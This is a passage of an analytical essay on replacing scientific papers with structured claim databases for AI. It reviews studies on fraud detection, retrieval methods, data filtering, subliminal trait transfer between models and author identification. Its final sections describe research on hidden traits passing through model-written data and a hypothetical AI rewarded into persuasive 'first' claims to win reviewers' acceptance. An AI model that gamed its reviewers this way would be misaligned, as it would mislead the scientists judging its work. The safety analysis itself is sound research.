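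All of this evidence comes from the social and behavioural sciences. Similar signals may exist in chemistry or cell biology, but they would need separate tests.

### Fraudulent papers

Fraud should be an easier case, because the authors know the data are false. In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (2014), Markowitz and Hancock compared 24 fraudulent papers by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel with 25 of his genuine ones. The fraudulent papers contained more words such as "extreme" and "profoundly" and fewer such as "somewhat". A model based on word categories classified 71 per cent of the papers correctly, compared with 51 per cent expected by chance.

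Wording was a much weaker sign of fraud across many authors. *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) compared 253 papers retracted for fraud, mostly biomedical, with 253 others matched by journal. The fraudulent papers had more jargon and were harder to read, but a model using these features classified 57 per cent of papers correctly. It correctly flagged 60 per cent of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the others. If 1 paper in 100 were fraudulent, a flag would raise the probability of fraud from 1 per cent to only 1.3 per cent.

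The warning signs also differ between studies:

| Feature of the writing | Studies that failed to replicate | Stapel's fraudulent papers | 253 fraudulent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of certainty | fewer | more | – |
| Adjectives | slightly more | fewer | – |
| Positive words | more | – | fewer |
| Abstract style, with few prepositions and quantifiers | more | – | more |

The findings on certainty conflict partly because the studies used different word lists. The list used for Stapel's papers includes "explicit" and "precise", while Herzenstein and colleagues' list includes "all" and "completed". An honest author with a weak result may also write differently from someone who invented the data. Still, Stapel's papers would have misled a program that treated confident wording as a sign of reliability.

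Detection seems to work better for paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts for paying customers, because they often reuse templates. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BERT on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of controls. Its accuracy was 0.91, and it flagged 9.9 per cent of 2.6 million cancer papers. The controls came mostly from leading journals, Taiwan and the Nordic countries, so the model may partly have learned to recognise prestige or nationality. To limit this, the researchers included some papers from Chinese institutions among the controls. They treat a flag as a reason to examine a paper more closely, not as an accusation of misconduct.

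This signal would disappear in a structured claim, because the repeated phrases would be gone and a fabricated finding about a gene and a tumour would have the same fields as a genuine one. A project could avoid this by screening the original text first and attaching any flag to the record.

### Do promotional words indicate novelty?

Promotional language may be a sign of originality. Peng and colleagues linked promotional words in grant proposals to funding and innovativeness at the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Proposals with more of these words also had higher predicted citations. Computer experiments that changed the words suggested that they improve a reader's impression of a proposal. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, a follow-up study of more than 11,000 applications, argues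 that such language is "not mainly rhetorical in nature" because it reflects innovativeness. It also calls for causal studies of how the words influence funding.

The words could both inform reviewers about an idea and make them like it more. But the innovativeness score came from the cited work, so a database with the reference list could calculate it without the adjectives. The adjectives would be worth keeping only if they predicted originality better than the references do. Citation counts are a poor test of this, because papers with promotional abstracts tend to be cited more anyway.

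The signal also gets weaker as more authors use it. Suppose 20 per cent of proposals are highly original, and the word "innovative" appears in 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. The word then raises the probability that a proposal is highly original from 20 to 27 per cent. If authors learn that the word helps, and its use rises to 90 per cent of the highly original proposals and 85 per cent of the rest, it raises the probability to only 21 per cent.

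The words "first" and "novel" often express a claim that someone can check. For example, "first trial of velsomine in adults over 70" is easy to check against a registry. Batalo and colleagues give the example "this treatment uses a novel approach", where deleting "novel" would remove the point of the sentence. A record could keep that point by stating what is new and which earlier work the authors compared it with.

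### The reasoning between findings

Imagine that the velsomine team had written a more candid discussion:

> We used a wrist monitor because people often misjudge how long they sleep. To our surprise, sleep ratings improved although sleep time did not. Caffeine is unlikely to explain this, since both groups drank similar amounts. Patients may be sleeping more deeply, which brain-wave recordings could test.

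An ordinary extractor would produce three accurate findings: ratings rose by 0.6 points, sleep time didn't change, and caffeine intake was similar. But the caffeine finding would look pointless without the alternative explanation it was meant to rule out. The records also wouldn't connect the first two findings or explain why the team trusted the monitor more than the patients. The record of Sun and David's strontium recipe also left out reasoning, in that case the reason for the unusual order of steps.

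The surprise is also useful because it shows that the authors had predicted something else, so their explanation came after the result and needs a new test. The idea about deeper sleep links the findings to the next experiment, which is what a scientist planning further work would most want to know, but a strict filter would probably delete it because it isn't a finding. A reader could come up with the same idea from the three records, but might not know what the authors know about how the patients behaved during the trial.

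However, a paper's account of its reasoning may not match how the work was done. Authors can find a pattern first and then write an introduction that seems to predict it. Herzenstein and colleagues measured how closely each study followed a classic story structure of scene, conflict and resolution. Studies with a stronger pattern of conflict and resolution were less likely to replicate (p = 0.035). They suggest that a good story can make weak results more convincing, although theory-driven papers may simply tend to have this structure. A database that stores motivation should therefore record it as the authors' account and, where possible, link it to a registration written before the results.

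### Signals that anyone can imitate

Authors can easily add "may", remove "groundbreaking" or replace a vague sentence with a longer one full of prepositions. If they know that a program scores a certain style highly, they can ask a language model to write in it. Herzenstein and colleagues warn that publishing their results could change how people write, and recommend retraining their model as new replications appear.

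AI editing could weaken these signals even if nobody is trying to cheat. If thousands of authors with different levels of confidence polish their prose with the same few models, their papers will probably sound more alike. In the essay experiment, language models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, which suggests that hedges may not survive editing either. But direct evidence is scarce. The SCORE papers date from 2009 to 2018, and Herzenstein and colleagues submitted their study in 2023, so neither collection can show whether the signals still work on papers written with current models.

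Scancar and colleagues expect generated text to make paper mills harder to detect, because the mills would no longer need fixed templates. *Scientific slop* (2026), an article about AI and genomics, argues that generated findings could outpace every detection method unless scientists get more credit for replicating results.

Specific statements are riskier to fake because someone can check them. An author risks nothing by writing "these results may not generalise", but could be caught if they falsely wrote "all 120 patients came from one sleep clinic". AI editing is also less likely to make such details uninformative, as long as it doesn't change the facts.

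### What could become a field

These differences suggest which parts of the wording a database should keep:

| In the paper | Possible field | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "In mice", "over four weeks" | species, population and duration, all mandatory | the detail may be in another section |
| "May", "suggests" | the original phrase and a coarse certainty level | conventions differ between fields |
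| A specific limitation | the limitation, linked to the claim it affects | authors may leave out the worst ones |
| "First", "novel" | what is new, and compared with which earlier work | somebody has to check the earlier work |
| A rejected explanation | the explanation and the evidence against it | one finding may bear on several explanations |
| Motivation, surprise | the authors' account, linked to any registration | authors may have written it after seeing the results |
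| An idea for the next experiment | a hypothesis, stored separately from findings | a later program may mistake it for a result |
| Signs of a template or an unreliable study | a score with the name and date of the model that produced it | it may become outdated or penalise a whole country |

I would prioritize the conditions and specific limitations, because they change what the claim means and readers can check them. The links between findings and explanations come next, though they take more work to extract. Scores that predict replication from writing style seem too weak and unstable to store as a property of a claim. A project that keeps the original text can recalculate them when better models appear.

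Structured claims don't need a field for promotional adjectives. A database for studying how scientists communicate could count them, but for most other purposes the reference list and a checked statement of what is new should be more useful.

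## How well can AI do science from claims instead of papers?

Every extra field makes a database more expensive to build, and a model may still do worse with the records than with the papers. Most studies that directly compare the two test question answering. A program searches a collection for material relevant to a question and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. The program may retrieve passages from plain text, retrieve triples from a knowledge graph, or follow the graph's links to find useful passages.

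### Answering questions

Language models answer questions poorly from bare triples. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of search under the same conditions, using GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write the answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, where most need one fact, and from HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, where most need several.

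| What the model received | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Passages found by text search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Passages found with the help of a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Triples did better only on questions that the collection couldn't answer, perhaps because a model with little information declines to guess more often. The graph helped with questions that needed several facts when it was used as an index to the text rather than a replacement for it.

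These collections consist mostly of encyclopedia and news articles, which contain little promotional language, so removing persuasion explains almost none of the drop of 25 to 35 points between passages and triples. Poor extraction explains part of it, since the graphs for Natural Questions and HotpotQA contained only about 66 per cent of the correct answers. If the model had always failed when the answer was missing and otherwise done as well as it did with passages, it would have scored about 39 on HotpotQA (0.658 × 60.0), but it scored 25. The triples must also have lost context that the model needed, or the search must have failed to find the right ones.

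*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared text search with graph methods on medical guidelines, which are closer to scientific papers. HippoRAG2 was the most accurate graph method on both simple factual questions and questions that required linking several facts. It answered 66.3 per cent of the simple questions correctly and 62.0 per cent of the linking questions, compared with 64.7 and 58.6 per cent for text search. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which organises a graph into groups and summarises them, scored 38.6 and 47.0 per cent. Graph methods can also use many more tokens. Text search gave the model about 950 tokens per question and HippoRAG2 about 1,020, but one form of Microsoft's method used more than 330,000.

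*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) found that models that can search plain text repeatedly partly make up for not having a graph, though graphs remained more reliable for questions that take several steps to answer. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups on questions about genes, drugs and diseases, and found that answers improved less than the retrieved material did.

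In *SelfGraphRAG* (2026), a trained graph search correctly answered 55.2 per cent of PubMedQA's yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, compared with 51.6 per cent for text search and 25.6 per cent for another graph method. The published figures imply that "yes" was the right answer about 55 per cent of the time, so always answering "yes" would have scored about as well as the trained graph search. The trained graph search did recognise some of the "no" and "maybe" cases, while text search recognised almost none.

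Richer records may do better than triples. The Large Knowledge Model, a database of about 1.4 billion claims, links each conclusion to its premises, the steps of the argument and the conditions under which it holds. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Knowledge Model*, had GPT-5.4 answer questions with help from different sources:

| Source | Chemistry (ChemBench) | Medicine (PubMedQA) | University science problems (SciBench) |
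|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Web search | 70.9% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| Commercial literature search | 72.8% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Large Knowledge Model | 74.1% | 81.4% | 90.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having any good source. On PubMedQA, claims beat commercial search by one question out of 500. The sources also cover different material, so the remaining advantage may come from better coverage rather than the claim format.

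### Combining papers and finding contradictions

Huang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test. GPT-4o wrote long answers from the same ten papers, with and without the claims and reasoning extracted from the top three. Adding these raised the F1 for citations, which reflects how well an answer's citations support its statements, by 5.3 points on one set of questions and 5.1 on another. The model had the text in both conditions, so the test doesn't show how it would have done with the structured claims alone. The claims also gave it more to read, and a stricter control would add the same amount of ordinary text from those three papers.

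Ding and colleagues, however, found that adding claims about how papers had cited one another to a model's prompt produced answers no better than those from passages alone. When they used the claims as extra search queries instead, the search found different passages. Their claims were single sentences without reasoning, which may be why the model treated them as background. The claims were more useful for a report on how other researchers had received a paper, because their opinions are scattered across many documents.

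AskChem's test shows a trade-off between citing papers and reporting details. Yan and colleagues gave five systems 30 chemistry questions that each required several papers. Without a search tool, 88.3 per cent of the paper identifiers that GPT-5.5 cited were real. With AskChem's claims, all of them were, and the average answer cited 18 verified papers instead of about 10, although a real identifier doesn't prove that the paper supports the sentence citing it. But on a measure of quantitative detail tied to citations, GPT-5.5 scored 5.9 with AskChem and 8.1 alone, while a research agent from Edison Scientific scored 29.2. The score with AskChem is probably low because many of its claims come from abstracts, which omit most measurements.

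Claims seem well suited to finding disagreements, since a program can compare two records more easily than two discussion sections. Huang and colleagues tested this with 279 scientific claims, letting each system return 50 papers per claim. The Large Knowledge Model found 67.8 per cent of the known contradicting papers and 75.8 per cent of the supporting ones, while the benchmark's own search program found 47.4 and 34.4 per cent. However, the Large Knowledge Model found at least one relevant paper for slightly fewer claims (85.3 per cent against 89.7). Language models had identified more than half of the relevant papers used for scoring, and the two search programs differ in more than the format of their records.

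Two records can seem to contradict each other because the studies used different doses or patients. The Large Knowledge Model therefore stores experimental conditions and searches them for an explanation of the disagreement, but Huang and colleagues haven't yet evaluated this search.

### Producing hypotheses

Some discoveries need only a few claims. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked them. Some papers discussed fish oil and blood viscosity, and others discussed blood viscosity and Raynaud's, so two triples could express the connection. King also describes Adam, a robot scientist that held background knowledge about yeast genes in formal logic, and chose and ran experiments to distinguish between hypotheses. Adam discovered new biology without reading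 persuasive prose, but within a narrow field that people had already formalised.

Evidence from newer systems is less clear. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes CAR, a system that turns up to 20 papers on a topic into a graph of problems, methods, results and limitations. A language model then develops an idea through four operations. It can link two unconnected items through a new one, carry a relation over to another pair by analogy, extend the graph by one step, or make an earlier proposal more specific. The program rejects operations that don't have the required form and records both accepted and rejected ones.

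Three language models compared the ideas with published work and rated their novelty out of 10. CAR scored 6.63 with GPT-5.4 and 6.74 with GLM-5.2. A rival agent that used the same papers but didn't build a graph scored 6.88 and 6.58. Neither difference was statistically significant. CAR's ideas seemed more feasible, by 0.60 and 1.19 points, but the rival was prompted to produce unconventional ideas, which could explain why its ideas were rated less feasible.

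Yu and colleagues then removed or changed parts of CAR in nine ways. None of these changes had a significant effect on novelty after correction for multiple comparisons. One change, which is especially relevant to claim databases, shuffled the labels on the relations, so that "improves" might replace "limits", but kept the items, their descriptions and the pattern of links. Novelty rose by 0.04 points with one model and fell by 0.19 with the other.

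Relations may still matter in science, because each item came with a technical description from which a model could often work out the correct relation. An idea can also score high on novelty without being correct, and the judges' ratings agreed only moderately with those of experts (rank correlation 0.39). With GLM-5.2, the uncertainty is wide enough that correct labels could help by nearly half a point. All nine variants used the same extracted items, so none of them shows what would happen if the model read the papers instead.

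A graph can make an AI scientist's work easier to check even if it doesn't improve the ideas. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe XCIENTIST, which stores source passages beside methods, baselines and experimental conditions. They checked whether its ideas matched the cited sources, whether the code matched the ideas, and whether the conclusions matched the experiments. Adding up their counts over three research tasks gives these totals:

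| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems combined |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches | 3 | 14 |
| Impossible to verify | 26 (7%) | 172 (50%) |

Most of the advantage comes from better records rather than fewer proven errors. XCIENTIST also has separate programs that check each stage, so the graph may account for only part of the advantage.

Knowing who made a claim can also help predict discoveries. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) found that models predicted future discoveries better when they took into account what human scientists were studying. Researchers who already study both a material and a property are the most likely to connect them. Removing authors' names from a database of claims would therefore lose information that could support such predictions.

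But a model could predict scientists' next findings well by learning their habits, such as favoring popular amines and genes, without identifying what is most worth knowing. Sourati and Evans also used their model to look for promising ideas that people were unlikely to reach soon, which also requires modeling where people work.

### Training on claims or on reasoning

All the systems above use language models that had already learned from ordinary text. There is much less evidence about training a model on claims. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained two small models on relations from a large medical database and gave a third model, LLaMA 3 8B, relevant parts of the same database when it answered questions. LLaMA did better, but it is a much larger model, so we can't tell from this result whether it is better to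 train a model on the relations or to supply them when it answers.

Other researchers have rewritten web pages as cleaner prose, textbook passages or questions and answers, but they usually train models on the rewrites together with the originals. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose rarer content, while training on edited versions of real text is safer. In science, the rarer content might be an unusual recipe or an exception to a rule.

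Xu and colleagues did almost the opposite of filtering papers down to claims. They kept every section of 1.8 million papers word for word and had a language model add what the authors might have been thinking. It wrote an imagined request for the paper, an overall plan, and a passage of deliberation before each section. This roughly doubled the length. They then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of either this material or plain papers, plus the same amount of general text.

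On writing tests, the models trained with added deliberation averaged between 53.5 and 54.3, compared with 52.1 for the model trained on plain papers, although they had seen only about half as much of the authors' own text. On a small test of questions about full papers, they scored between 38.5 and 43.0, compared with 35.9 for the plain-paper model. The model without either kind of extra training scored 39.8, so training on plain papers seems to have made the model slightly worse at this task.

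A model wrote the added passages after seeing the finished sections, so they don't record how anyone did the research. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the authors' real deliberation is unknown. Much of the invented deliberation is about presentation, and in one version the word "reader" appears about 17 times per 10,000 words. The experiment therefore suggests that material about planning and explaining helps a model to write papers. It doesn't test whether the same material helps a model to discover anything, nor does it compare the plain-paper model with the others on general reasoning.

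None of these studies compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on papers and the other on claims extracted from those papers. This comparison matters most for a scientific AI trained on a filtered literature.

### What is hard to convert

A large part of a paper isn't prose. *Lit3R* (2026) divided 27,487 AI papers into about 2.6 million pieces, of which 12.8 per cent were equations or algorithms, 12.5 per cent were figures and 8.3 per cent were tables. A program that reads only the body text would miss this third of the pieces, though not necessarily a third of the information.

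Tables are the easiest of these to convert, if the program keeps each number with its row, column and unit. Figures are harder. A survival curve shows when two treatments start to differ, but a record might contain only a single hazard ratio. *TechRAG* (2026) notes that engineering papers often put critical content in figures that text extraction can't capture, so it searches images of the pages as well as the text. A claim database could likewise link to the original figure so that a model that can read images can examine it.

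Proofs can't be shortened the way experimental findings can. "A continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum" is a good structured claim, but if an extractor drops "closed", it becomes false, since 1/x has no maximum on the interval 0 < x ≤ 1. A reader with the proof could find where the argument needs the missing condition, but a reader with only the claim would have to attempt a proof or find a counterexample. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language that a computer checks, but this usually makes them longer.

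Laboratory procedures depend on order, timing and technique. A record may give the temperature and ingredients but not how quickly to add them or what the mixture should look like before the next step. The Large Knowledge Model extracts sequences of steps and groups similar procedures, which keeps more than a list of conditions would. It can't recover a detail that was never written down because everyone in the laboratory knew it.

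Even ordinary hypotheses can be hard to extract. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) gave four language models the full text of social and behavioural science papers. Their F1 scores were between 0.26 and 0.45 for finding the hypothesis and between 0.18 and 0.36 for finding the statistical evidence for it. These scores probably understate the models' performance, because the answer key listed only one hypothesis per paper and a model could choose another valid one. But a record that paired a hypothesis with the wrong evidence would be misleading even if both parts were accurate.

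### An experiment to separate the losses

A model could do worse with claims than with papers for several reasons. If the velsomine record omits "groundbreaking", the filter has removed persuasion. If it omits the reason for using a wrist monitor, the format probably had no field for it, so the loss comes from compression. If it gives the wrong number of patients, the extractor made a mistake. Existing comparisons usually don't separate these causes. Project Alexandria's tests, for example, show how many facts a model can still recover, but not why the others were lost.

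An experiment could give the same model four versions of each paper:

| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| Full text | the paper as published |
| Neutral full text | the same methods, results, reasoning and hedges, without hype and with overstatements corrected |
| Claims with hedges | structured claims with numbers, conditions and the authors' expressions of uncertainty |
| Claims without hedges | the same claims with those expressions deleted |

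Comparing the model's performance on full text and neutral full text would show the effect of removing persuasion. Comparing neutral full text with claims that keep their hedges would show the combined effect of compression and extraction errors, and deleting the hedges would show how much they contribute. To separate compression from extraction errors, experts could correct and complete the claims for some of the papers, using the same format. If the model did much better with the corrected claims, developers would need a better extractor, but if it did no better, they would need to add fields to the format.

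The neutral version should add nothing that isn't in the paper. The rewriters of the cancer abstracts added missing results as well as changing the wording, which made it impossible to measure the effect of wording alone. Rewriting can also change how a model responds in ways unrelated to persuasion, so some papers should have an extra version that paraphrases the text but keeps its promotional tone.

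The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of versions. Questions about facts stated in the paper favour the full text, and an answer key taken from a spun paper would reward a model for repeating the spin. The test should include questions with independent answers, such as whether a larger trial later confirmed the benefit or whether another team replicated the finding. It should also ask the model to predict the result of a follow-up experiment, which would test whether the rewriting had removed useful reasoning. The papers and follow-up results should be newer than the model's training data, so it can't answer from memory.

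Neutral full text would probably do about as well as the original on factual questions and better on judging treatments, since spin strongly affected the language models that Yun and colleagues tested. Claims might do well on both but worse on predicting follow-up experiments, where the authors' explanations and surprises could help. If so, a neutral version of the whole paper would be a better source for a scientific AI than a database of claims, at least for planning research.

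Detecting a small difference would require a fairly large test. Suppose that switching from full text to neutral text turns 9 per cent of answers from wrong to right and 6 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 3 percentage points. An experiment would need about 1,300 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. Questions about the same paper aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need many hundreds of papers, each with a carefully checked neutral version.

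## Would an AI trained on such claims know less about people?

An AI trained on such claims would probably learn somewhat less about people, but no published experiment appears to have tested models trained on papers against models trained on claims for knowledge of persuasion, intentions and audiences. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that removed other kinds of knowledge from training data.

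The safety hope also depends on training the model from scratch, because a general model that developers adapt to science already knows a great deal about people. Training from scratch takes a lot of text. The Large Knowledge Model's 1.4 billion claims would come to about 42 billion tokens at 30 tokens each. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens for each of their models, though they did not intend the models to be competitive. Developers with too few claims would be tempted to start from a general model.

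### What the claims would still teach

Some scientific findings are about persuasion. One record would state that spin raises clinicians' ratings of a treatment, and another that promotional words are associated with higher odds of winning a grant. Neither record contains persuasive language, but an AI trained on them could begin to learn how to persuade people.

Developers could leave out psychology, economics and research on science itself. Medicine is harder to separate, because a sleep trial with a placebo group shows how much people's ratings improve when they only expect to feel better. The records also carry information about the scientists:

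| What stays in the database | What a model could learn from it | What removing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about people | what people want and what influences them | much of medicine and all of social science |
| Names, dates and sponsors | who tends to report which results | the means to count independent teams |
| Citation links | who works with whom, and whose claims they repeat | the means to trace a claim to its evidence |
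| The uneven choice of subjects | what scientists and funders care about | nothing can remove it except new experiments |

The safety aim conflicts with the aim of detecting bias. A model trained on thousands of empty result fields, along with the regulator's files, could learn which results people prefer not to publish.

### Removing a topic

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a subject from a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. They chose biology that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

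The filtered models scored at about chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 300 million tokens of further training on it, far longer than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

A claim filter usually removes part of a document, which is closer to what Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical words and phrases from web pages and kept the rest. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with only one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Filtering also slightly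 reduced knowledge of biology, because biology is closely related to medicine.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a body of facts, but knowledge of people lacks the distinctive vocabulary that medicine has. A list of terms would catch few of the sentences that reveal what a reviewer wants to hear. Structured claims have an advantage because their fixed fields leave most such sentences out.

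Free-text fields weaken that advantage. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from French phrases quoted in English documents. A model could learn scientific rhetoric in the same way from the verbatim quotations that AskChem stores beside its claims.

A filtered model can also catch up quickly. In *DETER* (2026), the largest model trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or roughly ten papers, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This is far below O'Brien's 300 million tokens, probably because the experiments measured different things. Predicting text depends partly on vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien's questions tested specialised facts. Persuasion depends heavily on style, so I think the lower figure is the more relevant warning.

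A model can also use what it reads without further training. O'Brien's filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A scientific AI could likewise learn about its users from their messages, even if it knew very little about people beforehand.

### Hints spread across many records

A model may still work out a fact after every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training language models on documents that each contained only a fragment of the evidence. One model was trained on clues about a city identified only by a code, and could then identify the city as Paris. Others were trained on individual coin flips and could determine whether the coin was biased, or on pairs of inputs and outputs and could define the function that connected them.

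Scientific claims contain hints of this kind about scientists. If nearly all published trials of a drug favour it, a model can learn to expect favourable results without any training text saying that journals are more likely to publish them. It may not have a concept of a journal, though. The model that identified Paris had already been trained on text about Paris, so it only had to match the clues to that city. A model trained from scratch on claims would have to form the idea of an author who wants to get published, which seems much harder.

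Later work shows that a small clue can change a model's behavior broadly when the model has the relevant background knowledge. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave generally as if it were from that century. Obsolete drug names and old dates in a claim database might have a similar effect on a general model. In a model that hadn't learned the relevant history, they would probably only mark some records as different from others.

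An AI could learn something more useful from the names in the provenance. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable than from unreliable ones. A scientific AI could learn in this way to trust one laboratory more than another, which is knowledge about people that most users would want it to have.

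### Traits from the extractor

The claims may also carry traces of the model that wrote them. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher wrote but that is unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher that had been told to love owls produced sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had removed any outputs that referred to the trait.

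Gisler and colleagues tried something closer to neutral rewriting. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model given no such instruction about an animal.

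| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in the student's preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The dolphin effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. So checking that each rewritten claim means the same as its source would not rule out this kind of transfer.

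The effect is not too much of a worry here, partly because it usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a comparison student whose teacher lacked the skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the need for a shared base model to components of the signal that are specific to each model.

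The effect can be fragile even between copies of one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training. Without that instruction the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent of an untrained copy. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's training service, whose method isn't public, so it isn't clear whether their result is equally fragile.

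A scientific AI trained from scratch would not share a base model with its extractor, which should prevent most such transfer. This protection may be incomplete, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the data covers a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that some hints of the trait remained in the text in that work, so the student models may have learned part of it from those hints.

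If developers instead adapt a copy of the extractor, subliminal learning becomes more likely, but the copy already has knowledge about people, so the remaining danger is that it acquires an unwanted preference or goal. Records that contain only copied numbers should be safer than records with prose, because the source paper determines the digits of a correctly copied hazard ratio, whereas the teacher model in the owl experiment generated its own numbers.

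### Recognising the authors

Removing names from the records would not make them anonymous. In *The Myth of the Double-Blind Review?* (2003), Hill and Provost tested several methods of identifying authors by computer from citations alone. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, in *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), trained a program on papers by 2,070 prolific authors. From the surnames in a paper's reference list, it correctly named one of the paper's authors 54.3 per cent of the time, while random guessing would almost never succeed. Without citations to the authors' own work, the program was still correct 43.3 per cent of the time.

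The program did better with the reference list than with the paper's first 512 words, from which it got 49.7 per cent right. A database that discards the prose but keeps the citations would therefore keep a strong clue to who wrote each paper. Authors with few papers are harder to identify. *Citations Beyond Self Citations* (Matsubara and Singh, 2020) used a much larger and more varied collection, and its program included a true author among its ten best guesses for 40.3 per cent of papers.

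The subject of a paper may also reveal who wrote it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave a language model titles and abstracts and asked it to choose the author from five experts in the field. The model was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for human researchers. Chance is 20 per cent, so the model did about twice as well as guessing, and the human figure is suspiciously low. The paper attributes the model's success to how scientists choose and frame problems, which structured claims would partly preserve. But the abstracts also contained the authors' style, so repeating the test with claims extracted from the same abstracts would show how well the model can still identify the author.

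Recognising an author takes much less information than persuading one. A model might learn that 40 records came from the same group and that the group reports unusually large effects. To manipulate a member of that group, it would also need information about how that person responds to arguments, which reference lists don't show.

### Knowing how to persuade, and trying to

A model can learn a great deal about persuasion without tending to persuade people. Filtering its training data may reduce what it learns about persuasion without weakening any tendency to persuade. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They point to experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

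A model can also become inclined to persuade through the training that follows pretraining. Suppose scientists accept 20 per cent of an AI's ordinary proposals and 30 per cent of those that promise to be "the first". If each acceptance counts as a reward, the AI will tend to make that promise more often. About 300 proposals of each kind would be enough to detect the difference reliably. This could happen even if the AI had no representation of why the phrase works or of its readers' minds.

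It also seems possible in practice to persuade people without understanding minds well. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 could talk others into choosing a particular policy. When the target was a perfectly rational program whose knowledge and values o3 had to discover by asking, o3 did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. When the targets were people, o3 did better than the human persuaders, especially when it could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric.

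This result suggests that a model may be persuasive without a good theory of other minds, so removing facts about beliefs and desires is not enough. But o3 had learned its rhetoric from human writing, and rewriting papers as structured claims removes rhetoric more thoroughly than anything else. A model trained on such claims might have to rediscover rhetoric through reinforcement learning, which would at least take time and leave a record of the attempts.

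Bengio and colleagues aim to remove the inclination itself. They would never let the effects of their Predictor's released answers influence its training, so it would have no reward for changing anyone's mind. Their safety argument relies on assumptions about how training behaves, and it doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. If their approach works, though, it matters much less whether the AI is ignorant of people.

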